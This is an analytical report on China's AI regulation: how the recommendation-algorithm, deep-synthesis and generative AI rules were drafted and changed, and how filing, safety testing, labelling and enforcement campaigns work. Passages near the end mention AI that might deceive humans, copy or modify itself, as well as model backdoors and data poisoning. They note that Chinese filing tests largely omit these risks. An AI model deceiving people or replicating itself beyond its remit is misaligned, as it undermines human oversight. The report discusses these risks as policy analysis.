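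The authorities punished companies long before they had a specific rule to apply. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app replaced its default feed of social news with one called "New Era", after a slogan of Xi's. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes, and Zhang apologised publicly.

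Some of the complaints were fair. State television had caught Toutiao showing shady medical advertisements, and an employee of a different news app told Sheehan that its team put more sexual content into users' feeds whenever the monthly audience dipped. But Sheehan thinks the main issue was who chose the news. Since 1949 the Party had nearly always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence. Toutiao let an algorithm choose, and showed each reader different stories.

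Early in 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies, universities and state bodies led in practice by CAICT, to study AI's effect on online content. A new alliance committee worked on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes together. It drafted a pledge for companies to sign. It also drafted technical requirements for recommending news, which became an official certification by 2020, and asked companies for descriptions of software for making or detecting deepfakes.

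The CAC issued its first rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2019, as part of a wider regulation on online content. It told platforms to use personalisation to promote "positive" information and to adjust lists of hot topics by hand. It also gave users a right to make choices, but didn't explain what that meant. According to Sheehan, Chinese regulators often issue a rough rule quickly, see how it works and then replace or extend it. The pandemic delayed the replacement for the 2019 rules until the Party's Central Committee asked for it in December 2020.

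### The delivery riders

In September 2020 Renwu, a magazine belonging to a state-owned publisher, published a long article, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". About six million people delivered food in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, set deadlines and calculated pay, and competition between the companies kept shortening delivery times and lowering pay. The article described riders who ran red lights to keep up, and one who died under a bus. Much of its analysis came from Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping, who had surveyed riders for years and built on American research about algorithms.

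The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. State media joined the criticism. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and later that month seven agencies told them to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. In August the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms, with a provision on workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry were the reason for it. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University also connected the two when the draft came out, in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021).

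The article on workers was already in the draft, as Article 17 of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), though Sheehan discusses it as though the CAC had added it between the draft and the final version. The CAC made a smaller change to the article in the final version, which mentions workers' lawful rights to pay and rest, where the draft mentioned only their rights and interests.

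The riders had much less success than the journalists. Police often detained strike leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and soon after, police arrested a prominent labour organiser. Officials were willing to act on the complaint after a state-owned magazine made it, but they did not let workers organise around it.

### Face swaps and a new name for deepfakes

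Chinese interest in deepfakes came partly from abroad. Almost all the earliest state media articles about them cited American research. Deepfakes reached the general public in February 2019, when an internet user known as Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with the actress Yang Mi's face in place of Athena Chu's. It went viral, and after two days of criticism the user took it down and apologised. In April a subcommittee of the legislature added a ban on faking a person's likeness to its draft of the Civil Code, explaining that "some ministries" had raised the problem.

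That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Users worried about privacy and false information, and journalists questioned the CAC's deputy director about the app. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued rules on online audio and video. The rules banned the use of deep learning to make fake news and required clear labels on false recordings. Sheehan thinks officials wrote the rules in a hurry to answer the outcry over Zao, which would explain why they were so vague. In February the public had mostly been arguing about actors' rights, but by December an official was warning, in the CAC's answers to reporters, that deepfakes could pose risks to political, national and public security.

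Tencent had a lot to lose from strict rules because its messaging app WeChat, streaming platforms, film studio and successful games could all use AI-made content. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report that called it "amateur and unscientific" to use the word "deepfake" for all such content, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute admitted the dangers of fraud and election interference, reviewed American and European bills, and asked governments not to rush. In July its website presented the Civil Code as the first to include "AI deep synthesis". Tencent also advised regulators to "be prudent" in a white paper on AI, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*.

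According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. In January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft regulation, but the CAC's explanatory note, in the Chinese part of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), still cites the Party's 2020 call for rules on "deepfakes". The word "deepfake" also remains in use outside the law, as in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026), the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's English summary of an article that two of its researchers wrote for a Xinhua institute.

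Sheehan suspects that Tencent's report partly backfired. Officials had been thinking mainly of face swaps, but Tencent wanted to show how useful the technology was and described a much wider range of products. The CAC then regulated the whole range, including AI-written text and image enhancement. The law firm Han Kun (2022), which cites the Tencent report, showed clients how the draft would apply to the faces, voices and movements of virtual humans.

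However, the CAC's earlier documents could also explain the wide scope. The draft defines deep synthesis as the use of "generative and synthesizing" algorithms, with deep learning and virtual reality as the main examples. The 2019 rules on audio and video had already paired deep learning with virtual reality, and the 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms had listed "generative or synthetic" algorithms as a type. But the 2019 rules did not cover text, and the CAC wrote the recommendation draft after Tencent's report, so Tencent may still have influenced the scope.

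### Inside the drafting

The CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law seems to have drafted both regulations. Sheehan infers this partly from which bureau collected public comments. The CAC knew how to control online content but had limited expertise in AI, so it depended on outsiders. A single regulation can involve more than a hundred experts, and officials ask some of them to write parts of the text. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries. The CAC's note on the deepfake rules describes visits to companies, research institutes and universities, and seminars with technical and legal experts, without naming anyone.

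The State Administration for Market Regulation, the competition authority, joined as a signatory of the final algorithm rules, which include an article against monopolistic behaviour that was not in the published draft. Sheehan thinks the authority probably asked for it. The change was smaller than it looks, because the draft had already banned "self-preferencing" and improper competition. The CAC also added a ban on algorithm-made fake news and protections for the elderly, and deleted a ban on discriminatory user tags, the labels an app attaches to people to decide what to show them.

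The deepfake rules became milder in some respects. The draft required prominent labels on all content from a list of services, including chatbots and synthetic voices. The final version requires them only where the content might confuse or mislead the public. The CAC also dropped the regulation's own fines and a duty to stop the spread of unlabelled content. Companies would have welcomed these changes, but there is no public record of who asked for them.

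The idea for the algorithm registry may have come from scholars. The registry is a government database in which companies must file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, proposed one in 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. During the consultations on the algorithm rules, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. But Chinese ministries have long kept registers of building projects, websites and much else, and the CAC set one up for blockchains in 2019, so officials may not have needed either suggestion.

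### The duties and how far anyone can check them

The final algorithm rules, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), deal with content, users' rights and business conduct, and never mention artificial intelligence by name. The final deepfake rules, in the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, deal with forbidden content, consent and labelling, and neither regulation covers loss of control over AI.

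| Duty | Article | Can an inspector check it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users switch off personalised recommendations | Algorithms, 17 | Yes, by opening the app | Fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| File influential algorithms within 10 working days | Algorithms, 24 | Yes, in the registry | Fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| Don't lead users into addiction or excessive spending | Algorithms, 8 | Hardly, with no threshold | Fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
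| Spread "positive energy" | Algorithms, 6 | No | Under other laws |
| Show "mainstream" content on front pages and hot lists | Algorithms, 11 | Partly: staff must be able to intervene, but "mainstream" is a political judgement | Under other laws |
| Protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns | Algorithms, 20 | Partly, under labour law | Under other laws |
| Don't set unreasonably different prices for different users | Algorithms, 21 | Partly, but "unreasonably" is undefined | Under other laws |
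| Verify users' identities before they can publish | Deep synthesis, 9 | Yes | Under other laws |
| Prompt users to get consent before editing a person's face or voice | Deep synthesis, 14 | Yes, for the prompt | Under other laws |
| Label content that could mislead the public | Deep synthesis, 17 | Mostly | Under other laws |
| Keep to the "correct political direction" | Deep synthesis, 4 | No | Under other laws |

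The algorithm rules set their own fines mostly for breaches of duties that an inspector can check. The draft also set fines for breaches of the duty on front pages and hot lists, but the CAC moved that duty to the group it enforces through other laws. The maximum fine rose from 30,000 yuan in the draft to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in the final rules. It generally applies only if a company refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious. Creemers pointed out about the draft that such sums are tiny for companies with billions in revenue. The CAC can also order a service to stop updating its content, which is a more serious threat to a news or video app.

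Some of the duties that are easy to check may have little effect. Helen Toner, then at CSET, doubted that many people would turn off recommendations on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, since the recommendations make the app enjoyable. She also wondered how an app designed to hold people's attention could comply with a ban on addicting them. Deleting tags doesn't change much if the algorithm relies mainly on what a person watches and for how long.

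Vague duties sometimes changed what companies did. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that loosening the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan reported to the registry that it calculates four delivery times and gives the rider the longest. These are the companies' own accounts, and riders still seem to work in gruelling conditions.

The duty to spread "positive energy" is too vague for companies to be sure they are meeting it or for anyone to enforce it consistently. Officials can still cite it when they summon a company's managers, as they summoned Toutiao's before the duty existed. Labeling requirements became more precise over time. A technical standard clarified them in 2023, and the CAC's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites both regulations as part of its legal basis.

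Both regulations apply to companies that provide online services. They give people some protection against those companies, but Creemers and Sheehan note that the rules do little to protect people from the state's use of algorithms.

### How much the tracing proves

The evidence is strongest in the case of the delivery riders. The magazine article came first, the CAC's text deals with the same complaint, and people who advised on the draft confirmed the link. But the State Council and seven agencies had made similar demands a few weeks before the CAC published its draft, during Xi's campaign against inequality. The article very probably set these events off, but the CAC might have copied the demand from the other agencies, and nobody can tell whether it would have acted on riders without the article.

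Sheehan shows that Tencent's term was new in 2020 and that the CAC adopted it less than two years later. How it got into the draft "remains a mystery", in Sheehan's words. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked it up because it was useful. It is even harder to tell whether the new name made the rules less strict.

Published sources also overrepresent influence exerted through articles and reports, which are easy to find, while a phone call from a company or a note from another ministry leaves no public trace. State media searches show when a term became public, but officials may have discussed it in private long before. Interviews fill some of these gaps, but advisers may overestimate their own part in a regulation, and some scholars advertise their role.

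The two cases are also very similar. The same bureau apparently drafted both regulations at around the same time, and the CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. An agency that deals mainly with industry or trade might pay less attention to a magazine article. Because Sheehan began with finished regulations, the study includes only ideas that succeeded. Officials presumably ignored proposals from other journalists, scholars and companies, and it is impossible to say how often outsiders change Chinese AI policy without knowing how many proposals failed.

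## What changed between the draft and final rules on generative AI

The CAC issued its rules on deepfakes on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As written, the rules already covered most AI-made text, images and sound, but CAC officials soon found them inadequate. Sheehan suggests this was because labels suit fake videos better than chatbot answers, and because the rules applied only to services provided over the internet.

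On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI and gave the public until 10 May to comment. The final version, the Interim Measures, came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima 2025), a comparison of the two texts by a law professor at Kobe University, describes an abrupt turn towards innovation. That is true of the clauses on accuracy and development but much less true of those on content, and a few duties became stricter.

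### The two texts side by side

Huang, Toner and colleagues translated the draft for DigiChina as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The wording of the final text below comes from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which reproduces China Law Translate's version.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
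|---|---|---|
| Output | "shall be true and accurate" | Take steps to "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content" |
| Training data | "Be able to ensure" truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Employ effective measures" to increase them |
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Correcting a model | Prevent bad output from recurring "within three months" | Act "promptly", and report to the authorities |
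| The regulation's own penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Warnings and suspension, no fines |
| Identity | Users must give "real identity information" | No such clause |
| Overuse | Protect all users from addiction | Protect minors |
| Support for development | One short article | Two of the four articles in a new chapter |

The clauses on truth caused the most trouble for developers. Chatbots sometimes produce plausible but false text, known as hallucinations, and nobody knew how to build a model that didn't. Sheehan called the standard for training data "potentially impossible", since developers collect text and images from millions of websites. Kawashima points out that a strict reading of the draft would have allowed no hallucinations when a service launched, while the final text allows some. The CAC also tied the duty to "the characteristics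 of the service type", which would let regulators expect less of a storytelling app than of a medical one.

The final rules expanded one duty on training by requiring that any foundation models developers used, as well as their data, come from lawful sources. Foundation models are large general models on which others build products, so this affects companies that build on someone else's model.

The final rules added an explicit exemption for companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun expected the exemption to lighten the burden on developers while they were still building a model, and to reassure businesses that wanted AI for internal work. The duties on training data still apply once a developer opens its service to the public. The words "to the public" were already in the draft, although The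 China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls them an important addition.

The exemption also lets a company build a very capable model and use it internally without any duty under the Measures. Neither version mentions loss of control. Kawashima notes that ethics rules cover some of this exempted work. In September 2023, MOST and nine other bodies issued review measures that require a second review by experts for research on highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks.

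The draft's three-month deadline would have been expensive. The China Project says it would have forced companies to retrain models outside their normal schedule, including old models they still supported, and would have hurt open-source developers most. The final text has no fixed deadline, and the requirement covers only "illegal content", where the draft covered anything that broke the Measures. But the CAC added a duty to report such content to the authorities. Companies must also report users who break the law and keep records of their violations. The draft only required companies to cut users off, though on wider grounds that included spam and offences against "social virtue".

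In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, the accounting firm PwC China (2023) saw the removal of fines from the final rules as a sign that regulators preferred to guide companies before punishing them. Regulators can still fine a company under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, so the change matters only for breaches that no other law covers.

Removing the identity-check requirement probably changed even less. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to ask users for their identity, and the draft only repeated that rule. Kawashima therefore sees no major change, but mentions a commentary that found the legal position unclear.

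Some of the loosened rules had protected users. The draft barred companies from profiling users based on what they typed, and from sharing that text with others unless a law allowed it. The CAC dropped the ban on profiling and kept a ban on "illegally" sharing the text, although it also told companies not to collect unnecessary personal information. The final rules also gave companies more protection for trade secrets. Under the draft, regulators could require companies to hand over details of their data and algorithms that could influence users' trust or choices. Under the final version, companies explain these matters to inspectors, who must keep them confidential.

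The new chapter has articles encouraging the sharing of computing power, the opening of public data, and Chinese work on algorithms and chips. The China Project links the sharing of computing power to American export controls, and the opening of public data to a shortage of Chinese-language data online. The state only "encourages" or "promotes" these things, so the articles impose no obligations, but they publicly commit the CAC to aims that belong to other ministries. Article 3 does the same by promising "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service and its risk.

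### The duties that survived

The duties on content changed little. Providers must still uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a Party list of twelve values including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and honesty. They must not generate material that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The CAC added harm to national security and to the nation's image to the banned content, and extended the duty to users as well as providers.

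The CAC removed a vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order" and limited the list of banned content to material that other laws and regulations already prohibit. Kawashima considers this more predictable for companies. But those laws are broad, and officials interpret them.

Developers had argued that no one could guarantee that a model's output would be true. The same argument applies to forbidden output, because a model that sometimes invents facts will sometimes say something banned about Taiwan. The CAC accepted the argument for factual accuracy but still prohibited banned political content outright. The duty to correct and report illegal content suggests that regulators expected failures despite the ban.

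Several other duties survived:

- Providers bear responsibility as producers of the content, even when they only sell access to a model through a programming interface. According to Kawashima, this brings the CAC's 2019 rules on online content to bear on chatbots. The China Project notes that the division of responsibility between a model's developer and the companies building apps on it was still unsettled.
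- Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and an entry in the algorithm registry. The draft required both of every public service. A testing standard later filled in the details.
- Providers must write clear rules for the people who label training data, train them and check samples of their work.
- Images and video need labels under the deepfake rules.

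The CAC also added an article that lets it have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking them. Kawashima cites press reports that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group to cut off access to ChatGPT on their platforms by February 2023, and that more than 100 generative AI apps disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store that August.

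Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, read the final Measures as a politically motivated choice to slow generative AI down. The content duties kept from the draft give that reading some support. The exemption for research and internal use counts against it, since a government that wanted to slow the technology would be unlikely to exempt laboratories.

### From April to July

The CAC wrote the draft while China faced the shock of ChatGPT, a weak economy and American chip controls. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the chatbot caused fears of losing both the technological competition and ideological control. The April draft deals almost entirely with ideological control.

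Chinese scholars soon held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. At a conference at Renmin University in Beijing about two weeks after its release, Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, said that requiring accurate output conflicted with the way generative AI works. Wu wanted regulators to concentrate at first on illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT, objected to requiring that all training data and output be true.

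Baidu had an obvious interest in the rules because it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group of invited users a month before the draft. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Baidu and other large companies also lobbied quietly. The evidence for this is thin, since the newspaper article Carnegie cites there dates from 16 March, almost four weeks before the draft. It can support the account of Ernie Bot's launch but not of lobbying over the rules.

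Meanwhile, on 28 April, the Politburo said that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" (translated by Heide in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*). It also called for an "innovation ecosystem" and attention to risk prevention. No earlier Politburo statement had promoted general AI. In early May, Xi urged the country to seize the opportunities of AI (Pan, *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*).

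The city of Beijing followed within weeks with plans to subsidise and pool computing power for developers of large models, a need it called "urgent". It also set up a "data partnership" with nine initial members. Its plans included independent model evaluations and research on "intent alignment", meaning methods for making a model do what people want. The CAC did not address this technical side of AI safety in either the draft or the final rules.

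According to the order that issued the Measures, the CAC adopted them at a meeting on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period closed and six weeks after it released the draft. Six other bodies agreed to the text: the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The order, dated 10 July, doesn't give the dates of their agreement.

The CAC published the draft alone, but other ministries also signed the final rules, including the NDRC and MOST, which had signed neither of the earlier AI regulations. The NDRC's signature is better evidence of its interest than its place in the list of signatories, which follows the State Council's usual order and puts the Ministry of Education above MOST. The China Project, however, sees the listing of the NDRC and MOST above MIIT and the police as a clear sign of emphasis on innovation. A new article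 also protected the other ministries' jurisdiction by naming eight kinds of department that share responsibility for supervision.

### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

On 14 July, the day after the rules came out, the business magazine Caijing published legal scholar Zhang Linghan's guide to their "six highlights". The guide's title ended with the slogan 不发展是最大的不安全. Carnegie translates this as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" and notes that people in Party circles often used the phrase. A more literal translation is "not developing is the greatest lack of *anquan*".

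The slogan changes what counts as a threat. The April draft treated what a chatbot might say as the danger, and strict rules reduced it. If the larger danger is that China depends on foreign technology or falls behind a rival, strict rules can increase it. A security regulator could therefore say it was protecting security by loosening its rules, and people who wanted softer rules didn't have to argue that security mattered less.

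The official wording is more cautious. Under Article 3, the state places "equal emphasis on development and security". A month later, China Daily described the Measures as "designed to promote the development of generative AI", but in the same news story a CAC official, Luo Fengying, still listed the accuracy and authenticity of AI-generated content among the urgent problems.

The slogan also covers only the danger of being weak, but a powerful AI system could cause accidents or escape control even in a country that had developed very fast. Zhang's article can't show why the CAC changed its mind, since it appeared after the decision, but it does show how a well-informed scholar explained the result to Chinese businesses the next day.

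### Who changed the text

Carnegie argues that experts and companies drove the changes, and that the final version reflected many of the experts' suggestions. Han Kun and PwC China also say that the CAC took in a great deal of public comment, and The China Project thinks the language was probably softened because of consultation with industry. The best evidence is that the changes closely match the complaints. Wu and Cheng criticized the clauses on truth, and the CAC rewrote them. Wu asked for more attention to illegal use, and the article on illegal use became more detailed.

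But the leadership may already have chosen growth. Kawashima thinks it highly likely that the Politburo had the draft in mind on 28 April, and points out that its sentence on AI puts development and innovation before risk. Kawashima sees the same turn in competition policy, where regulators had brought fewer prominent cases against internet platforms since 2022. On this view, the CAC had written the draft to suit its own mission, and the growth-minded parts of the Party and government corrected it. Kawashima also suggests that the military, which usually favours control, may have supported innovation here because it wants better AI, though there is no direct evidence for this.

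The Politburo's sentence is weaker evidence than it looks. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the South China Morning Post, read the same statement as the leaders publicly expressing their worries about risk. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023), Xi chaired a meeting on 30 May that stressed political security and better governance of AI. This was after the CAC had adopted the Measures, so the leadership had not simply stopped worrying.

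ChatGPT, the chip controls and the weak economy all came before the draft, so they can't explain why the CAC wrote one text in April and another in May, unless something in those six weeks made it respond to them. The comments, the Politburo statement and the objections of other ministries all came in that period, so the published texts alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

Some of the softening may have been routine. The CAC had also removed the fines from its deepfake rules and narrowed their labelling requirement between the draft and final text, before ChatGPT existed and in the middle of the crackdown on technology companies. A regulator that expects to bargain may propose stricter rules than it needs. But the rewritten clauses on truth and the new articles on development went further than those earlier changes, so habit explains at most part of the softening.

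The submitted comments would show whether the CAC borrowed anyone's wording, and dated internal drafts would be even better evidence. If the CAC had already replaced "ensure" with "increase" before 28 April, the Politburo's statement could not have prompted the change. If the changes came only after a ministry's written objection, outside experts would look less important. Even then, it would be hard to separate the experts from the ministries, because Cheng's institute belongs to MIIT, one of the ministries that signed the final text.

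The most plausible account combines the two views. The Politburo could tell the CAC in a single sentence to make room for development, but the CAC needed people who understood the technology to explain how to regulate training data. Those people had little influence over the political clauses, which Chinese scholars and companies have almost no freedom to criticise in public.

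## How the rules are applied: registration, testing and enforcement

The Interim Measures cover security assessments and the algorithm registry in a single article. The CAC has developed that article into a procedure that works much like licensing, although officials call it filing.

### Filing an algorithm and filing a chatbot

Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company has ten working days after it starts offering a service to register the algorithm. According to an overview Han Kun published in April 2026, the rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results or dispatch workers. The deepfake rules extended the duty to register to companies that supply the technology to others.

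The Carnegie Endowment notes that the CAC later adapted this registry for generative AI. Filing a generative AI service is more demanding because it covers the whole service, including the model's origin, the training data and the content controls, and the company must finish it before launch. Applications built on a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter procedure, registration, at the CAC's local office. The Chinese terms differ (备案 for filing, 登记 for registration), but English-language reports often call both registration.

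Companies often assume that the model developer's filing covers them. *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide that the legal website Mondaq published in August 2026, describes a company that added a filed model to its own product and thought it had nothing more to do, until local regulators made it complete the procedure. The guide explains that writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a document library normally requires only registration. Running an unfiled open-source model on the company's own servers requires a full filing if the public can use it. No published rule specifies how much retraining turns a filed model into a new one. A tool that only employees use needs neither registration nor filing.

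### One chatbot, from model to launch

A company in Hangzhou that has trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public must file the service through the CAC's local office, because it controls the model. It also files its text-generating algorithm under the deepfake rules.

Next, the company assesses itself using the tests in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which the committee wrote to support the Interim Measures. The national standard GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), followed in November 2025 and kept the same numbers.

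| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
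| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly. Of the thresholds in the 2025 standard, only the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass mark are among the main requirements. The others are in an appendix of reference methods, which leaves some room to argue about them.

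The pass mark is 90 percent, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, even though the Interim Measures ban such content outright. But the mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, and the company can block many of the bad answers with keyword lists and classifiers (smaller models that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable).

The chatbot also can't pass by refusing every political question. The questions it should answer must include at least 20 each on China's system, beliefs, image, history, heroic martyrs and several other subjects. A model that refuses to answer whenever a user mentions the political system would exceed the 5 percent limit. The developer has to train it to give acceptable answers, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

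The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Under the 2024 requirements, three people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. A company may report that it doesn't meet a requirement if it explains why and either shows that another measure works as well or gives a plan for complying.

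The regulator's own tests are the least visible step. The 2025 standard is meant for supervising departments and outside evaluators as well as companies, and its appendix gives a method for checking each requirement. Under this method, an evaluator reads the logs, samples at least 10 percent of the data-source records, interviews the person in charge of intellectual property and types test questions into the chatbot. The CAC's notices on filing contain no test questions or scores, so outsiders can't tell how closely its officials follow the method or how they choose their questions.

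The company can launch once the CAC has accepted the filing. It must show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page. The CAC repeated this requirement in its November 2026 notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

After the launch the company must monitor its chatbot, take complaints and repeat the safety assessment after every important model update. Under the 2024 requirements, it had to take measures such as suspending users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the company set these limits. In September 2025 TC260 also issued an emergency guide. According to a review of 2025 on Mondaq, companies should under the guide report serious incidents, such as grave breaches of socialist values or large data leaks, immediately if they happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000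 users or could have a bad effect on society.

### What the tests look for

Both versions of the requirements list the same 31 risks. Of these, 29 concern unacceptable content: eight breaches of socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The other two, inaccurate answers and useless ones, concern reliability and apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information or automatic control. None concerns the security of the model itself. Harm to a person's health could cover dangerous instructions, but the drafters don't say so explicitly.

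The question bank has a similar balance, with at least 850 questions on political, illegal and discriminatory content and as few as 40 on reliability.

The 2025 standard also has technical safety requirements. Companies must look for backdoors, audit their code, watch for attacks through user input, and separate the computers that train the model from those that run it. None of these requirements has a pass mark like the one for content. For backdoors, the evaluator checks that the company has a method for finding them and records of using it, which doesn't show whether the method works.

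TC260's 2024 requirements included one sentence telling companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for uses such as writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but TC260 attached no test to it. The sentence doesn't appear among the requirements of the 2025 standard, and TC260 now deals with such dangers mainly in its voluntary Framework. A company can therefore file a chatbot without showing anything about loss of control.

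### How many services have filed

The CAC's totals show fast growth.

| Period | Services filed | Total at end | Applications registered | Total at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | None reported | None reported |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

The 2025 figures are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest figures are from the CAC's November notice. Filings are concentrated in a few places. Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

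Registration sped up during 2026. Local offices registered about 24 applications a month from January to April, 50 a month from May to August, and 112 a month in September and October. The CAC began a campaign against unfiled services on 30 April. The campaign probably pushed some companies to register, though the number of AI products was growing anyway.

### Labels

Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in its metadata. The hidden label states that the content is synthetic and includes the provider's name or code and a number for the item. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and add a warning when the content is declared or suspected to be AI-generated.

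Users can ask for a copy without a visible label, for example of an advertising poster. The provider may supply one if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. People can also remove labels, and the 2026 campaign targeted the sale of tools and tutorials for doing so. In February 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC cracked down on false information that people had spread without AI labels.

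Hidden labels are useful only if other companies' software can read them. The CAC's Shanghai office helped set up an alliance in which more than 30 companies tested whether they could recognise each other's labels. Labels can also matter in court. In an earlier copyright case, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI platform had not taken reasonable care, partly because it had not labelled its output clearly.

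### Campaigns and penalties

The CAC's campaigns are called Qinglang, roughly "clear and bright". One that began in November 2024 dealt with recommendation algorithms, including those that trap users in information cocoons or set different prices for different users. In August 2025 companies in Beijing began publishing explanations of their algorithms under the CAC's guidance. According to the review on Mondaq, there was no known case of regulators punishing a company for failing to publish one.

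The 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI first targeted unfiled models and weak controls on training data, then rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts. By June the Shanghai office reported that 15 platforms and other AI services had removed or blocked more than 820,000 items, acted against 1,400 accounts and taken down 2,700 AI agents.

The 2026 campaign was planned to last four months and had a wider range of targets. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* reports that the CAC began with unfiled models, unsafe training data, missing labels, poor safety management of open-source models and data poisoning (planting bad training data to change how a model behaves). The last two are closer to technical safety than anything in the list of 31 risks. By early July the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents and removed nine open-source datasets, according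 to etnet's *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* (2026). When the campaign began, only 1,398 services and applications had completed filing or registration. The 14,000 had broken various rules, and the CAC didn't say how many were unfiled, but much of the market was clearly not complying.

Companies do much of the enforcement. Huawei's app store now checks that AI apps have a filing and proper labels, so an unfiled app can lose access to the store's customers without any official contacting its developer.

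From July the campaign focused on harmful content. By 2 September the CAC had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to a notice that Xinhua republished.

| Date | Who | Problem | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Two websites, Lingxiang Zhiwen AI and Chongqing Shaobing Tuozhanmi | No security assessment or filing | Summoned and told to stop the service |
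| June 2025 | Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters | Vulgar content, with poor protection of minors | Summoned and told to fix it at once |
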